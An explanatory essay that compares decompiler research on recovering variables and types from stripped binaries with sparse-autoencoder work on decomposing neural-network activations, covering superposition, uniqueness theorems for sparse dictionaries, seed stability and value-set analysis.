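# What decompiler variable and type recovery research can teach activation decomposition

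## What a decompiler and an activation decomposition each try to recover

A decompiler turns a compiled program into readable code, close to what a programmer might have written. Security analysts use decompilers on malware, and on commercial or old software whose source code they don't have. Much of the difficulty lies in the program's data. Source code keeps data in named variables, each with a type such as "integer" or "list of characters". A compiled program has only numbered bytes of memory, so the decompiler must work out which bytes belong together and what they hold.

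Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have a similar problem. A running network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and nothing in the network marks which part of a list carries which piece of information. Activation decomposition is the attempt to split those lists into units that a person can understand one at a time. The software version of the problem is older, and *Type Inference on Executables* (Caballero and Lin, 2015) already compared 38 systems. How useful that experience is for neural networks depends on how alike the two problems are.

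### One function through the compiler

*TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) follows a small function written in C, called foo, which takes two pointers (values that are the addresses of other data). The first, buf, points to a string of characters, and the second, out, points to an unsigned integer, a whole number that cannot be negative. foo starts with a local variable, c, set to zero. If buf is not zero, foo calls the library function strlen to count the characters in the string and writes the count at the address in out. If the number at that address is then not zero, foo sets c to one less than that number. Finally, it returns c.

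A compiler turns this into instructions for a processor. The processor has registers, a handful of small storage slots inside the chip with names like eax and ebp, and it has memory, a long row of bytes in which each byte has an address. Every call to a function gets its own stretch of memory for inputs and local variables, the stack frame. As Krzyzanowski (2024), in *Stack frames*, explains, one register holds the frame's base address, and the code reaches each local variable by its offset, the distance in bytes from that base. For foo the base sits in ebp, and the central steps look like this (0xc is 12 in the hexadecimal notation that programmers use for addresses):

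| Source code | Compiled instructions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `c = 0` | `movl $0x0,-0xc(%ebp)` | Writes zero to the four bytes starting 12 below the base |
| `if (buf)` | `cmpl $0x0,0x8(%ebp)` | Compares the four bytes starting 8 above the base with zero |
| `*out = strlen(buf)` | `mov 0xc(%ebp),%edx`, then `mov %eax,(%edx)` | Loads the four bytes starting 12 above the base, then writes strlen's answer to the address they contain |
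| `c = *out - 1` | `sub $0x1,%eax`, then `mov %eax,-0xc(%ebp)` | Subtracts one and writes the result 12 below the base |

Offsets have replaced the names, with −12 for c, +8 for buf and +12 for out. A compiler can add debug information, which records where each source variable is stored and what type it has, usually in the DWARF format on Linux. Eager (2012), the chair of the DWARF committee, points out that these records let a programmer display a variable's type without looking it up in the source files. But companies often remove the records before they ship a program, to make the file smaller and to protect their methods, which leaves a stripped binary. A stripped binary still contains a few names, such as strlen, because the program has to find that function in a shared library when it runs.

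Compilation also removes the boundaries between variables. The compiled foo reserves 40 bytes of stack, but its instructions access only eight of them, four for c and four at the far end, where foo puts a copy of buf for strlen. An analyst has to infer where c ends from the pattern of accesses, because nothing marks it. This is easy in foo but quickly gets harder. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-byte character array followed by a four-byte integer. Processors handle an integer best when its address is a multiple of four, so the compiler leaves one unused byte, called padding, between the two. A decompiler can find where the array and the integer start, but it can't tell a three-element array plus a byte of padding from a four-element array whose last element the program never uses.

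A decompiler also has to recover types. Over a single call to foo, eax can hold the address of a string, a count of characters, the address in out, and the number stored at that address. The register is 32 bits wide throughout, and nothing in it distinguishes an address from a count. When Lee and colleagues ran Hex-Rays, a leading commercial decompiler, on foo, it typed buf correctly but typed both out and c as plain signed integers. The error is small for c but serious for out, because a reader of that output would not learn that out is an address.

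Recovery is worst for types that group several values. One such type is a struct, which puts several fields at fixed distances from a common starting address. Chen and colleagues show a struct for a point on a plane, with fractional numbers for x and y, that decompiles to an array of two fractional numbers. The bytes are the same, but the reader can no longer tell that this is a point, or which entry is which coordinate. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) uses a linked list as its test case, a chain of structs that each hold an integer and a pointer to the next. Three widely used decompilers, Hex-Rays, Ghidra and Binary Ninja, all identified the function's input as a pointer, but they printed it as a pointer to a single four-byte value, so their output didn't show the chain.

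Caballero and Lin define a variable by its starting offset within a region of memory, its size and its type. The region can be a stack frame, a heap block that the program requested while running, or a section of global memory, which lasts for the whole run. Variable recovery finds the offset and the size, and type recovery finds the type the programmer declared. Bosamiya and colleagues instead aim for type reconstruction, which builds types that fit what the program observably does with each value, whether or not the programmer chose those types.

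Lee and colleagues' listing of foo is also easy to analyse because every variable has a fixed location. Compiler optimisation, which rewrites code to make it faster or smaller, removes that regularity. *Stack Frame Layout On x86-64* (Bendersky, 2023) explains that compilers for 64-bit processors may do without the base register and measure offsets from the stack pointer, which marks the current end of the stack. gcc does this by default when it optimises. The stack pointer can move during the function, so the same variable may be at offset 16 in one instruction and at 24 in a later one. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a decompiler can then split it into two variables. Optimised code also reuses registers, so one register may hold a pointer early in a function and an unrelated integer later.

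### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network also has a fixed part, its parameters, and a changing part, its activations. The parameters are the numbers that training has set. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In a layer of neurons, each number is the output of one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so an activation there is a list of 512 numbers, or equally a point in 512-dimensional space.

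The obvious way to divide such a list is neuron by neuron, which works for some neurons but not others. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Researchers understood these well enough to rewrite the curve-detecting circuit from scratch. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

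Researchers therefore look for features, units that the network itself is supposed to use, and they usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, that is, as a particular weighted combination of neurons. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A little algebra shows how this could work. Suppose an activation x contains two features with directions d₁ and d₂, each of length one, at strengths a₁ and a₂:

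```
x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂
```

To read off the first feature, take the dot product of x with d₁:

```
d₁·x = a₁ + a₂(d₁·d₂)
```

If the two directions are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some readings pick up interference from other features. The interference disappears whenever a₂ is zero, so if most features are inactive most of the time, the network can gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference. In the toy networks that Olah describes, when features were always present, the networks gave some of them one dimension each and did not represent the rest. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them, up to five in two dimensions.

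For large models, the evidence for superposition is less direct. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether superposition actually occurs in them or is merely a useful way to think. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either. Their example is a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two situations, even though no features overlap.

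### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The most popular tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

```
z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x ≈ W_dec z + b_dec
loss = ‖x − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|
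```

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation x into a longer list z. The function ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, so many entries can be exactly zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, a unit that the method has learned. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up those directions in proportion to z, plus a constant offset b_dec. The third line is what training minimises: the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active latents. The number λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the sparsity of z.

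Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. With 4,096 unknowns and 512 numbers to match, infinitely many lists z would rebuild a given activation equally well. The problem is solvable only because we assume the right z is mostly zeros. If real features are not sparse, the penalty steers the SAE away from them, and we could not tell from the reconstruction error alone.

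An SAE always returns latents, but a latent may not match a feature of the network, just as a decompiler always prints variables, whether or not the programmer declared them. Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful algorithms than SAEs partly because those algorithms might extract features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot read.

The two kinds of tool also use different evidence. Binary analysts distinguish static analysis, which works from a program's code without running it, from dynamic analysis, which works from recorded runs. SAE training is a narrow form of dynamic analysis, because it uses the recorded values but ignores every operation that later layers perform on them. A decompiler relies mainly on the operations. In `foo`, the evidence that `out` is a pointer is an instruction that uses it as an address, and an analyst could have learned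 little from the bits alone. Bricken and colleagues did not use a latent's effects on the output in training, so that those effects could serve as an independent check. But Sharkey and colleagues consider it a limitation that SAEs describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms and not the mechanisms themselves.

### Olah's comparison

Reverse engineers work out how a finished product functions without its design documents. The parallel between their work on software and the study of neural networks got its best-known statement from Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), an informal note that pairs the parts as follows:

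| Compiled program | Neural network | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| The binary | The parameters | Fixed instructions for the computation |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | What carries those instructions out |
| Memory | Activations of a layer | What changes during a run |
| A variable, or its location | A neuron or feature direction | One separately meaningful piece of that state |

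Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by going through what it does on each input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programs have the same problem, but reverse engineers can understand them because the code is a finite description that covers all inputs. For a network, the parameters are that description. But code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent. A line that sets y to x plus 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a parameter specifies how strongly one activation affects another, which explains nothing until we know what both activations represent. So reverse engineers have to segment memory into variables that make sense separately, and interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations. Olah concludes that this is arguably the central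 task of interpretability.

Olah argues that researchers would still need segmentation even if they only wanted to understand a network on realistic inputs, an idea Olah once found attractive. Those inputs fill a small part of the input space, but that part still has a great many dimensions, since any object could enter a natural photograph from any side. Some very simple transformers (the kind of network behind language models) need no segmentation because, unlike most networks, they can be described purely in terms of inputs and outputs. Some functions can likewise be described without mentioning their internal variables.

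The argument is convincing that an explanation of a network through its parameters needs some division of the activations, but it does not show that the pieces must be directions or that only one division is possible. The definition of a piece is also much weaker here than in software, where Caballero and Lin's offset, size and type determine what counts as a variable. In the note, Olah considers several definitions of "feature" and is satisfied with none of them. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it would admit a "car or cat" detector on the same terms as a car detector. "A property that humans can name" leaves out whatever humans do not understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this is fuzzy.

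### Where the comparison breaks down

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a less encouraging view of the same parallel. It consists of Neel Nanda's notes from a 2022 call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Nanda thought that the two fields have a similar mindset and that the split between static and dynamic analysis carries over, with weights in the place of code. But the notes record one large difference, which is that finding the representations is the hard part in a network, while in software the ones an analyst cares about are mostly those of the inputs, and these are standard and easy to find. For example, a program that opens an image will store its height and width and decompress it. Decompression involves a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere, so an analyst who sees a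 block of such multiplications in code that handles images can be fairly sure what the block does.

Yona's claim is about inputs in well-known formats, so it is consistent with the difficulties that Lee, Chen and Bosamiya and their colleagues report. Decompilers do badly on structs that one programmer invented for one program, which no published format covers. Networks therefore most resemble the part of software that is hardest to recover.

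Program variables and activation features are stored differently. Memory is divided into bytes, so there are finitely many ways to cut a 40-byte stack frame into consecutive pieces (2³⁹, or about 550 billion), whereas an activation is a continuous vector and a feature may point in any direction. Variables also rarely share space at the same moment. A register such as eax can hold several different things during a function, but it holds them one after another, and each read returns exactly what the last write put there. Features in superposition share the same neurons at the same time, so reading one also returns some of the others, and methods that place boundaries between bytes don't address this interference.

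Olah's note offers a partial remedy. Processors have operations that work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep one thing per byte. Similarly, many network layers apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with neurons. Olah calls this a privileged basis. Polysemantic neurons are exceptions to this tendency.

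A further difference is that a compiled program once had source code. In the talk, Olah says that programmers write source code and a compiler translates it, while training turns an objective into parameters with nothing like source code in between. This difference matters most for testing. A researcher can compile a program with debug information, keep that information as an answer key, strip the program and compare a tool's output with the key, though even for programs the key may not be the only correct answer. Nobody has such a key for a language model. The nearest substitute is a toy network whose features the researchers chose.

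Compilers also follow published conventions, such as an application binary interface (ABI), which specifies how compiled code passes inputs between functions, aligns data and represents types. Bendersky explains that under the ABI Linux uses on 64-bit processors, the first six integer or pointer inputs go in six named registers in a set order, and the rest go on the stack. The *AMD64 ABI Draft 0.99* (2007) places the stack inputs starting 16 bytes above the base pointer, and the Linux Foundation's *Linux Standard Base Core Specification for X86-64* requires conforming applications to follow this calling sequence. A similar rule for 32-bit code lets an analyst recognise offsets +8 and +12 in foo as its first and second inputs before looking at how foo uses them.

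These conventions have limits. Windows passes only four such inputs in registers, and the compiler can arrange variables inside a function largely freely. Neural networks have even fewer conventions. The architecture fixes how many neurons a layer has and which function each one applies, but no document specifies what each direction represents, and this may differ each time a network is trained. Bricken and colleagues did find similar features in separately trained models, which suggests that there are some regularities. Researchers have to discover these by comparing networks, while decompiler developers can look up the rules.

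## Proofs about what can be recovered

When researchers score a tool against debug information, they assume that a good enough tool could recover the source types from the stripped binary. Bosamiya and colleagues show that this is impossible for some programs. Mathematicians have studied a similar question about sparse dictionaries, and their theorems give conditions under which an activation decomposition has only one answer.

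### Two sources, one binary

The impossibility argument needs only one example. Suppose two source programs give some variable different types, and a compiler turns both into exactly the same binary. A tool that sees only the binary has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both, and at least one of those answers is wrong. Bosamiya and colleagues list four pairs of functions that compile to identical code under the compiler GCC 13.2, with optimisation on, for a 64-bit processor:

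| What differs | One source | The other source | What the shared code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Flips every bit of an 8-bit number | Flips every bit of a 32-bit number | Flips all 32 bits of a register |
| Pointers | Returns the address of element i in an array of characters | Adds two 64-bit integers | Adds two registers |
| Stack shape | Copies its input into two local variables and adds them | Copies its input into two fields of one struct and adds them | Writes to two places on the stack and adds them |
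| Operations | Starts from n and adds one, n times, in a loop | Multiplies n by two | Doubles n |

The sizes can differ because a caller of the 8-bit version reads only the lowest 8 bits of the result, so flipping the rest does no harm. The pointer example works because a character takes one byte, so the address of element i is the array's address plus i. In the stack example, both sources use C's `volatile` keyword, which forces the compiler to keep every read and write of a variable. In the last example, the optimiser replaces the loop with a doubling that gives the same result. This pair shows that the operations in a binary may not be the ones the programmer wrote, but it is not a counterexample about types, since both functions take and return an unsigned 32-bit integer.

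Real tools analyze more than one function, and the extra context can settle some of these cases. Code that calls the bit-flipping function may show whether the result is used as 8 bits or 32. Bosamiya and colleagues accept this, but reply that more context doesn't remove the problem, because similar counterexamples could be designed from larger pieces of code. They compare the situation to Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. They don't construct the larger examples, but their stack example suggests how to do it. A function's local variables are not visible to its callers, so two whole programs could differ only in whether those variables form a struct and still compile to the same binary. Running the programs would not help either, since identical binaries do the same thing on the same input.

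The argument shows that no tool can be right about every program, but a tool could still be right about most programs if one possible source is much more common than the others. For example, few programmers would double a number with a loop. Bosamiya and colleagues say the patterns behind their examples are pervasive, but they do not count how often real code is ambiguous.

### Reconstruction in place of recovery

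Bosamiya and colleagues conclude that type recovery has the wrong goal, since reverse engineers mostly want to know what a program does with its data, so they aim for type reconstruction instead. Their tool, TRex, builds what they call a structural type for each variable, which records the sizes in which the program copies the variable, the arithmetic it does on the variable, whether it uses the variable as an address, and which other fields lie at fixed distances from it. TRex picks the nearest C types only at the end, for human readers. In the pointer example, a structural type would record that the function does a 64-bit addition on the value, which is true of both sources. Calling the value a pointer or an integer would go beyond the evidence.

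Some details of a type leave no trace in behaviour. If a function receives a pointer to a struct of two integers and accesses only the first, static analysis of that function cannot detect the second. A struct whose first field is another struct generally looks the same as a flat struct, so TRex outputs the flat version.

Reconstruction also makes testing harder. If several sets of types fit the behaviour, matching the source no longer defines correctness, so Bosamiya and colleagues had to devise a new measure of quality.

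### When a sparse decomposition is unique

The theorems about activations come from sparse dictionary learning, the general problem of rebuilding vectors from a few entries of an unknown dictionary. Each activation has the form x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and the code z lists their strengths. A code is k-sparse if at most k of those strengths are non-zero. We can renumber the directions, or double the length of one and halve its strength, without changing x, so the theorems can show that D is unique only up to the order and scale of its columns.

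Suppose first that we know D. If two different k-sparse codes z and z′ rebuild the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer columns must be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest dependent set is the spark of D, and codes are unique if

```
spark(D) > 2k
```

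*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dictionary. But *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary meets the spark condition if the space has at least 2k dimensions. In a layer of 512 neurons, that allows up to 256 active latents.

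An SAE also has to learn the dictionary D. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that the true dictionary meets the spark condition and that the data contain enough examples of every combination of k directions. They prove that any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes is then the true one, up to the order and scale of its directions.

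The proof is short for k = 1. Each true direction occurs alone somewhere in the data, so an alternative dictionary must reconstruct it from a single direction parallel to it. Two true directions cannot share the same counterpart, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. Every true direction therefore has its own counterpart, and because the dictionaries are the same size, the alternative dictionary contains no other directions.

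For larger k, the theorem requires an enormous amount of data. One version needs k + 1 random examples of every combination. With 4,096 directions and k = 10, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ activations, while Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 × 10⁹. The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so fewer may be enough in practice. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer combinations need to appear, though their proof still requires many examples of each.

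Real activations may break other conditions too. Hillar and Sommer assume perfect reconstruction. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for noise and show that, if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to it. But SAE reconstruction errors are not obviously small. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2, and these explained 83 to 90 per cent of the variance.

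The theorems also need a limit on dictionary size. Without one, we could give every data point its own direction, and every code would have a single nonzero entry. Garfinkle and Hillar allow the learned dictionary to be somewhat larger than the true one, but each extra direction reduces the number of true directions they can guarantee to recover. We don't know where to set the limit for a language model because nobody knows how many features it has.

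Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, avoid this problem by looking for the smallest set of features. They accept any dictionary that matches this set or splits its members into finer parts. They require that each activation contains only a few features, that a feature is reasonably strong when present, that the directions are nearly perpendicular, and that features rarely occur together. For n features, the last condition means that any one feature must be present in well under 1/√n of another's appearances (1/√n is about 1.6 per cent for 4,096 features). Recovery in their simulations fell sharply near this threshold.

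I would expect language to break that condition often.

If a network has one feature for scientists and another for Einstein, the Einstein feature may appear only when the scientist feature does. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a proof for the opposite extreme, where features are so rare that almost every activation contains only one. In that case, a large enough SAE recovers the true features, and the solution is unique.

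### Three points and two dictionaries

A small example shows what can happen when features do occur together. Suppose the data consist of three activations, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). One dictionary contains the unit vectors (1,0) and (0,1). A larger one contains those two and the diagonal (1,1)/√2, which also has length one. Both rebuild the data exactly, at these L1 costs (the sum of the strengths, which is the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss):

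| Activation | Cost with two latents | Cost with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the dictionaries differ only in their penalty, which is lower for the larger one even if two features generated the data. The same holds for points off the diagonal. For an activation (a,b) with 0 < a < b, the penalty with two latents is a + b. The larger dictionary can use the diagonal at strength √2a and (0,1) at strength b − a, for a total of about b + 0.41a. If the penalty instead counted active latents, the larger dictionary would lower it only for points exactly on the diagonal.

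The larger dictionary uses three latents for three points, a trivial solution that a limit on dictionary size would exclude. If an SAE had only two latents and could only add them, the original pair would be the exact solution with the lowest loss. But an SAE for a language model has thousands of latents, and its designers do not know how many are too many.

The same three activations could also have come from three features, with (1,1) as a separate feature. No method that uses only the activations can determine which set of features produced them. Bosamiya and colleagues make the same argument about two sources.

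Researchers disagree about whether a combined latent is a mistake. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on toy data made of features that occur in sets, and the SAEs found composed features. One reader considered this a success for the SAE. Anders replied that it is a failure if the aim is to find the underlying features, but conceded that SAEs may be unable to learn which basis the data came from.

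### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and use only one. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further), and tests whether SAEs find such a set in GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

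To test completeness, they added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Latents with a close match tended to make the reconstructions worse unless the matching latents were removed, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

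To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

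There is strong evidence that SAEs of different sizes give different units for these two models. The evidence against atomicity is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The network can also use a direction as one unit even when that direction is close to a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Uniqueness can also fail among SAEs of the same size. Researchers test this by training SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability as agreement between such runs, up to the order and sign of the latents. Checking for agreement doesn't require knowing the true features, and they consider it a bare minimum because two runs that disagree cannot both have found those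 features.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order, and matched the latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42 per cent of latents met this threshold, and the figure was 30 per cent for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Some of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so being easy to interpret does not mean that another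 run would find the same latent.

How much SAEs from different runs agree depends heavily on their design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each activation, and found more agreement among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With an L1 penalty, 81 per cent were stable and almost none unstable, but explained variance fell from 89 to 83 per cent. Runs can also agree on an incorrect latent. In the three-point example, the L1 penalty could lead every run to the same diagonal.

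Two SAEs can also learn similar directions but activate them on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40 per cent of the latents that either SAE activated on a given input were active in both. When they allowed negative strengths, this overlap rose to 63 per cent. They also prove that directions and codes are nearly unique if reconstruction error is low, features occur in varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular. A variant based on this theory, with a more powerful encoder, gave almost identical results across runs on artificial data, but its overlap on Pythia was only 38 per cent.

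Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that differed between seeds together covered much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs learned different directions within the plane in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

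Decompilers have the same problem in the stack example, where the code shows which bytes the function uses but not whether they form a struct. A decompiler could report the bytes without specifying how they are grouped. Similarly, an SAE could report a subspace when its individual directions change from run to run.

### What "correct" could mean for a network

Unlike a program, whose source types existed even if nobody can recover them, a network never had a source. The uniqueness theorems don't supply a substitute ground truth, because they assume that a sparse dictionary generated the activations. If that assumption is false, a unique solution is only the unique best fit to a wrong model.

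Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define correct units as ones people can use to explain a model's decisions. From this they derive five requirements: each unit stands for one concept, no two units stand for the same one, the units cover all the relevant concepts, none goes unused, and only a few are active at a time. Whether units meet these requirements depends on which concepts the researcher wants and how fine they should be. For example, "blue square" could be one concept or two. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that researchers can directly check whether units match concepts only where the true relations are known, as in synthetic data.

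A behavioural standard is closer to type reconstruction. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. By that standard, a decomposition should fit what later layers do with the activations, so the weights of those layers count as evidence.

In the three-point example, this evidence might still not show which dictionary is better. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so both predict the network's output equally well, and the comparison depends on which gives the simpler account of the next layer. Suppose that layer has a neuron that depends only on the first coordinate. With two latents, the neuron responds to the latent (1,0). With three, it responds to either (1,0) or the diagonal, which is more complicated. Another neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive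 only for (1,1). With three latents, it responds to the diagonal alone, while with two it responds only when both are active. A network can contain both neurons, in which case each dictionary is simpler for one of them.

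## Finding variables from memory accesses in the code

No tool can recover every program's variables, but almost every instruction that uses memory specifies an address and a number of bytes, which gives some evidence of where the variables lie. Static analysis collects these accesses and places variable boundaries where they start and end. A network's weights offer similar evidence because they determine how each layer reads earlier activations.

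### Fixed offsets

The simplest method starts a new variable at every fixed offset in the code. *Type Learning for Binaries and its Applications* (Xu, Wen and Qin) uses this method on 32-bit programs, with offsets from ebp as in foo. *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables* (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2004) calls the resulting pieces abstract locations. Each runs from one fixed offset up to the next.

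This heuristic doesn't show which pieces are parts of the same variable. Suppose a function writes eight bytes at rbp−0x30 and eight more at rbp−0x28 (rbp is the 64-bit version of ebp, and the offsets are 48 and 40 in decimal). The source code may have declared two variables or one struct with two fields, as in Bosamiya and colleagues' stack example.

Zheng and colleagues show a C function with variables at these offsets. It stores 3 and 4 in the two four-byte fields of a point, p, through a pointer, pp. A loop then sets the five integers of an array, a, to zero, and a second loop does the same through another pointer, q.

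| Offset from rbp | What the instructions do there | Source variable |
|---|---|---|
| −0x40 and −0x3c | Read and write four bytes | The two loop counters |
| −0x38 | Write and read eight bytes | pp |
| −0x30 | Write eight bytes | q |
| −0x28 | Compute this address and store it in pp | p |
| −0x20 | Write four bytes at rbp−0x20+4i | a |
| −0x08 | Write eight bytes | None (a check value that the compiler added) |

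The heuristic gets the counters and the pointers right. But it treats p as a single eight-byte piece, because no instruction contains the offset of the second field, −0x24. It also makes the array 24 bytes long instead of 20, because the next offset in the code is −0x08. Balakrishnan and Reps give an example of the opposite error. Their example program fills the two halves of a ten-element array at the same time, so the offsets of the first and sixth elements both appear in the code, and the heuristic splits the array in two.

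### Value-set analysis

To find the boundary inside p, an analyst has to know which address a register contains when an instruction writes through it. Value-set analysis, which Balakrishnan and Reps propose, works this out for every point in the program. Like Caballero and Lin's definition of a variable, it locates data by region and offset, and it treats all the heap memory allocated by one instruction as a single region. For each register and abstract location, the analysis computes a set of the numbers and addresses that the register or location might hold. The analysis should be sound, meaning that the set includes every value that does occur, though it may also include values that never occur.

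In Zheng and colleagues' function, the analysis would find that pp holds the address −0x28 in the stack frame. The function loads that address into a register, writes four bytes at the address, and writes another four bytes starting 4 bytes after it. The second write therefore starts at −0x24, which gives the missing boundary.

The array needs a set of addresses. The analysis stores such sets as strided intervals, written s[l,u], meaning every s-th number from l to u. In the first loop, the counter i starts at 0 and grows by one on each pass. Following a long loop pass by pass could take forever, so the analysis uses a shortcut called widening: once it sees the upper limit grow, it sets the limit to infinity. The loop's own test, that i is at most 4, then brings the limit back down:

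```
i              ∈ 1[0, 4]
−0x20 + 4i     ∈ 4[−0x20, −0x10]
elements       = (0x20 − 0x10)/4 + 1 = 5
length         = 5 × 4 = 20 bytes
```

The five addresses are −0x20, −0x1c, −0x18, −0x14 and −0x10. Each write covers four bytes, so the array ends just before −0x0c and the four bytes after it are padding.

Without the stride, the range from −0x20 to −0x10 would also contain −0x1f. A four-byte access there would take three bytes from one element and one from the next, so the analysis would have to allow for pointers assembled from parts of two variables. A stride can also reveal a struct. If a loop writes four bytes at every eighth address, the data is probably an array of eight-byte structs whose first field is four bytes long.

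### Splitting memory by use

A second method, aggregate structure identification, turns these accesses into a layout. It treats each region as one run of bytes and splits it only where an access requires a boundary. The result is a tree whose nodes are structs, arrays or pieces that no access divides. If the program copies one stretch of bytes to another, the method gives both the same structure because it assumes that a copy preserves the layout.

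*DIVINE* (Balakrishnan and Reps) alternates the two analyses. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, 2007) explains why one round may not be enough. The value-set analysis tracks values of up to four bytes, so it cannot follow two pointers that the first layout leaves in one eight-byte piece. Once the layout separates them, the next round can follow both and find the accesses made through them. A chain of structs that point to one another may take one round per link. The process must end because no piece can be smaller than a byte.

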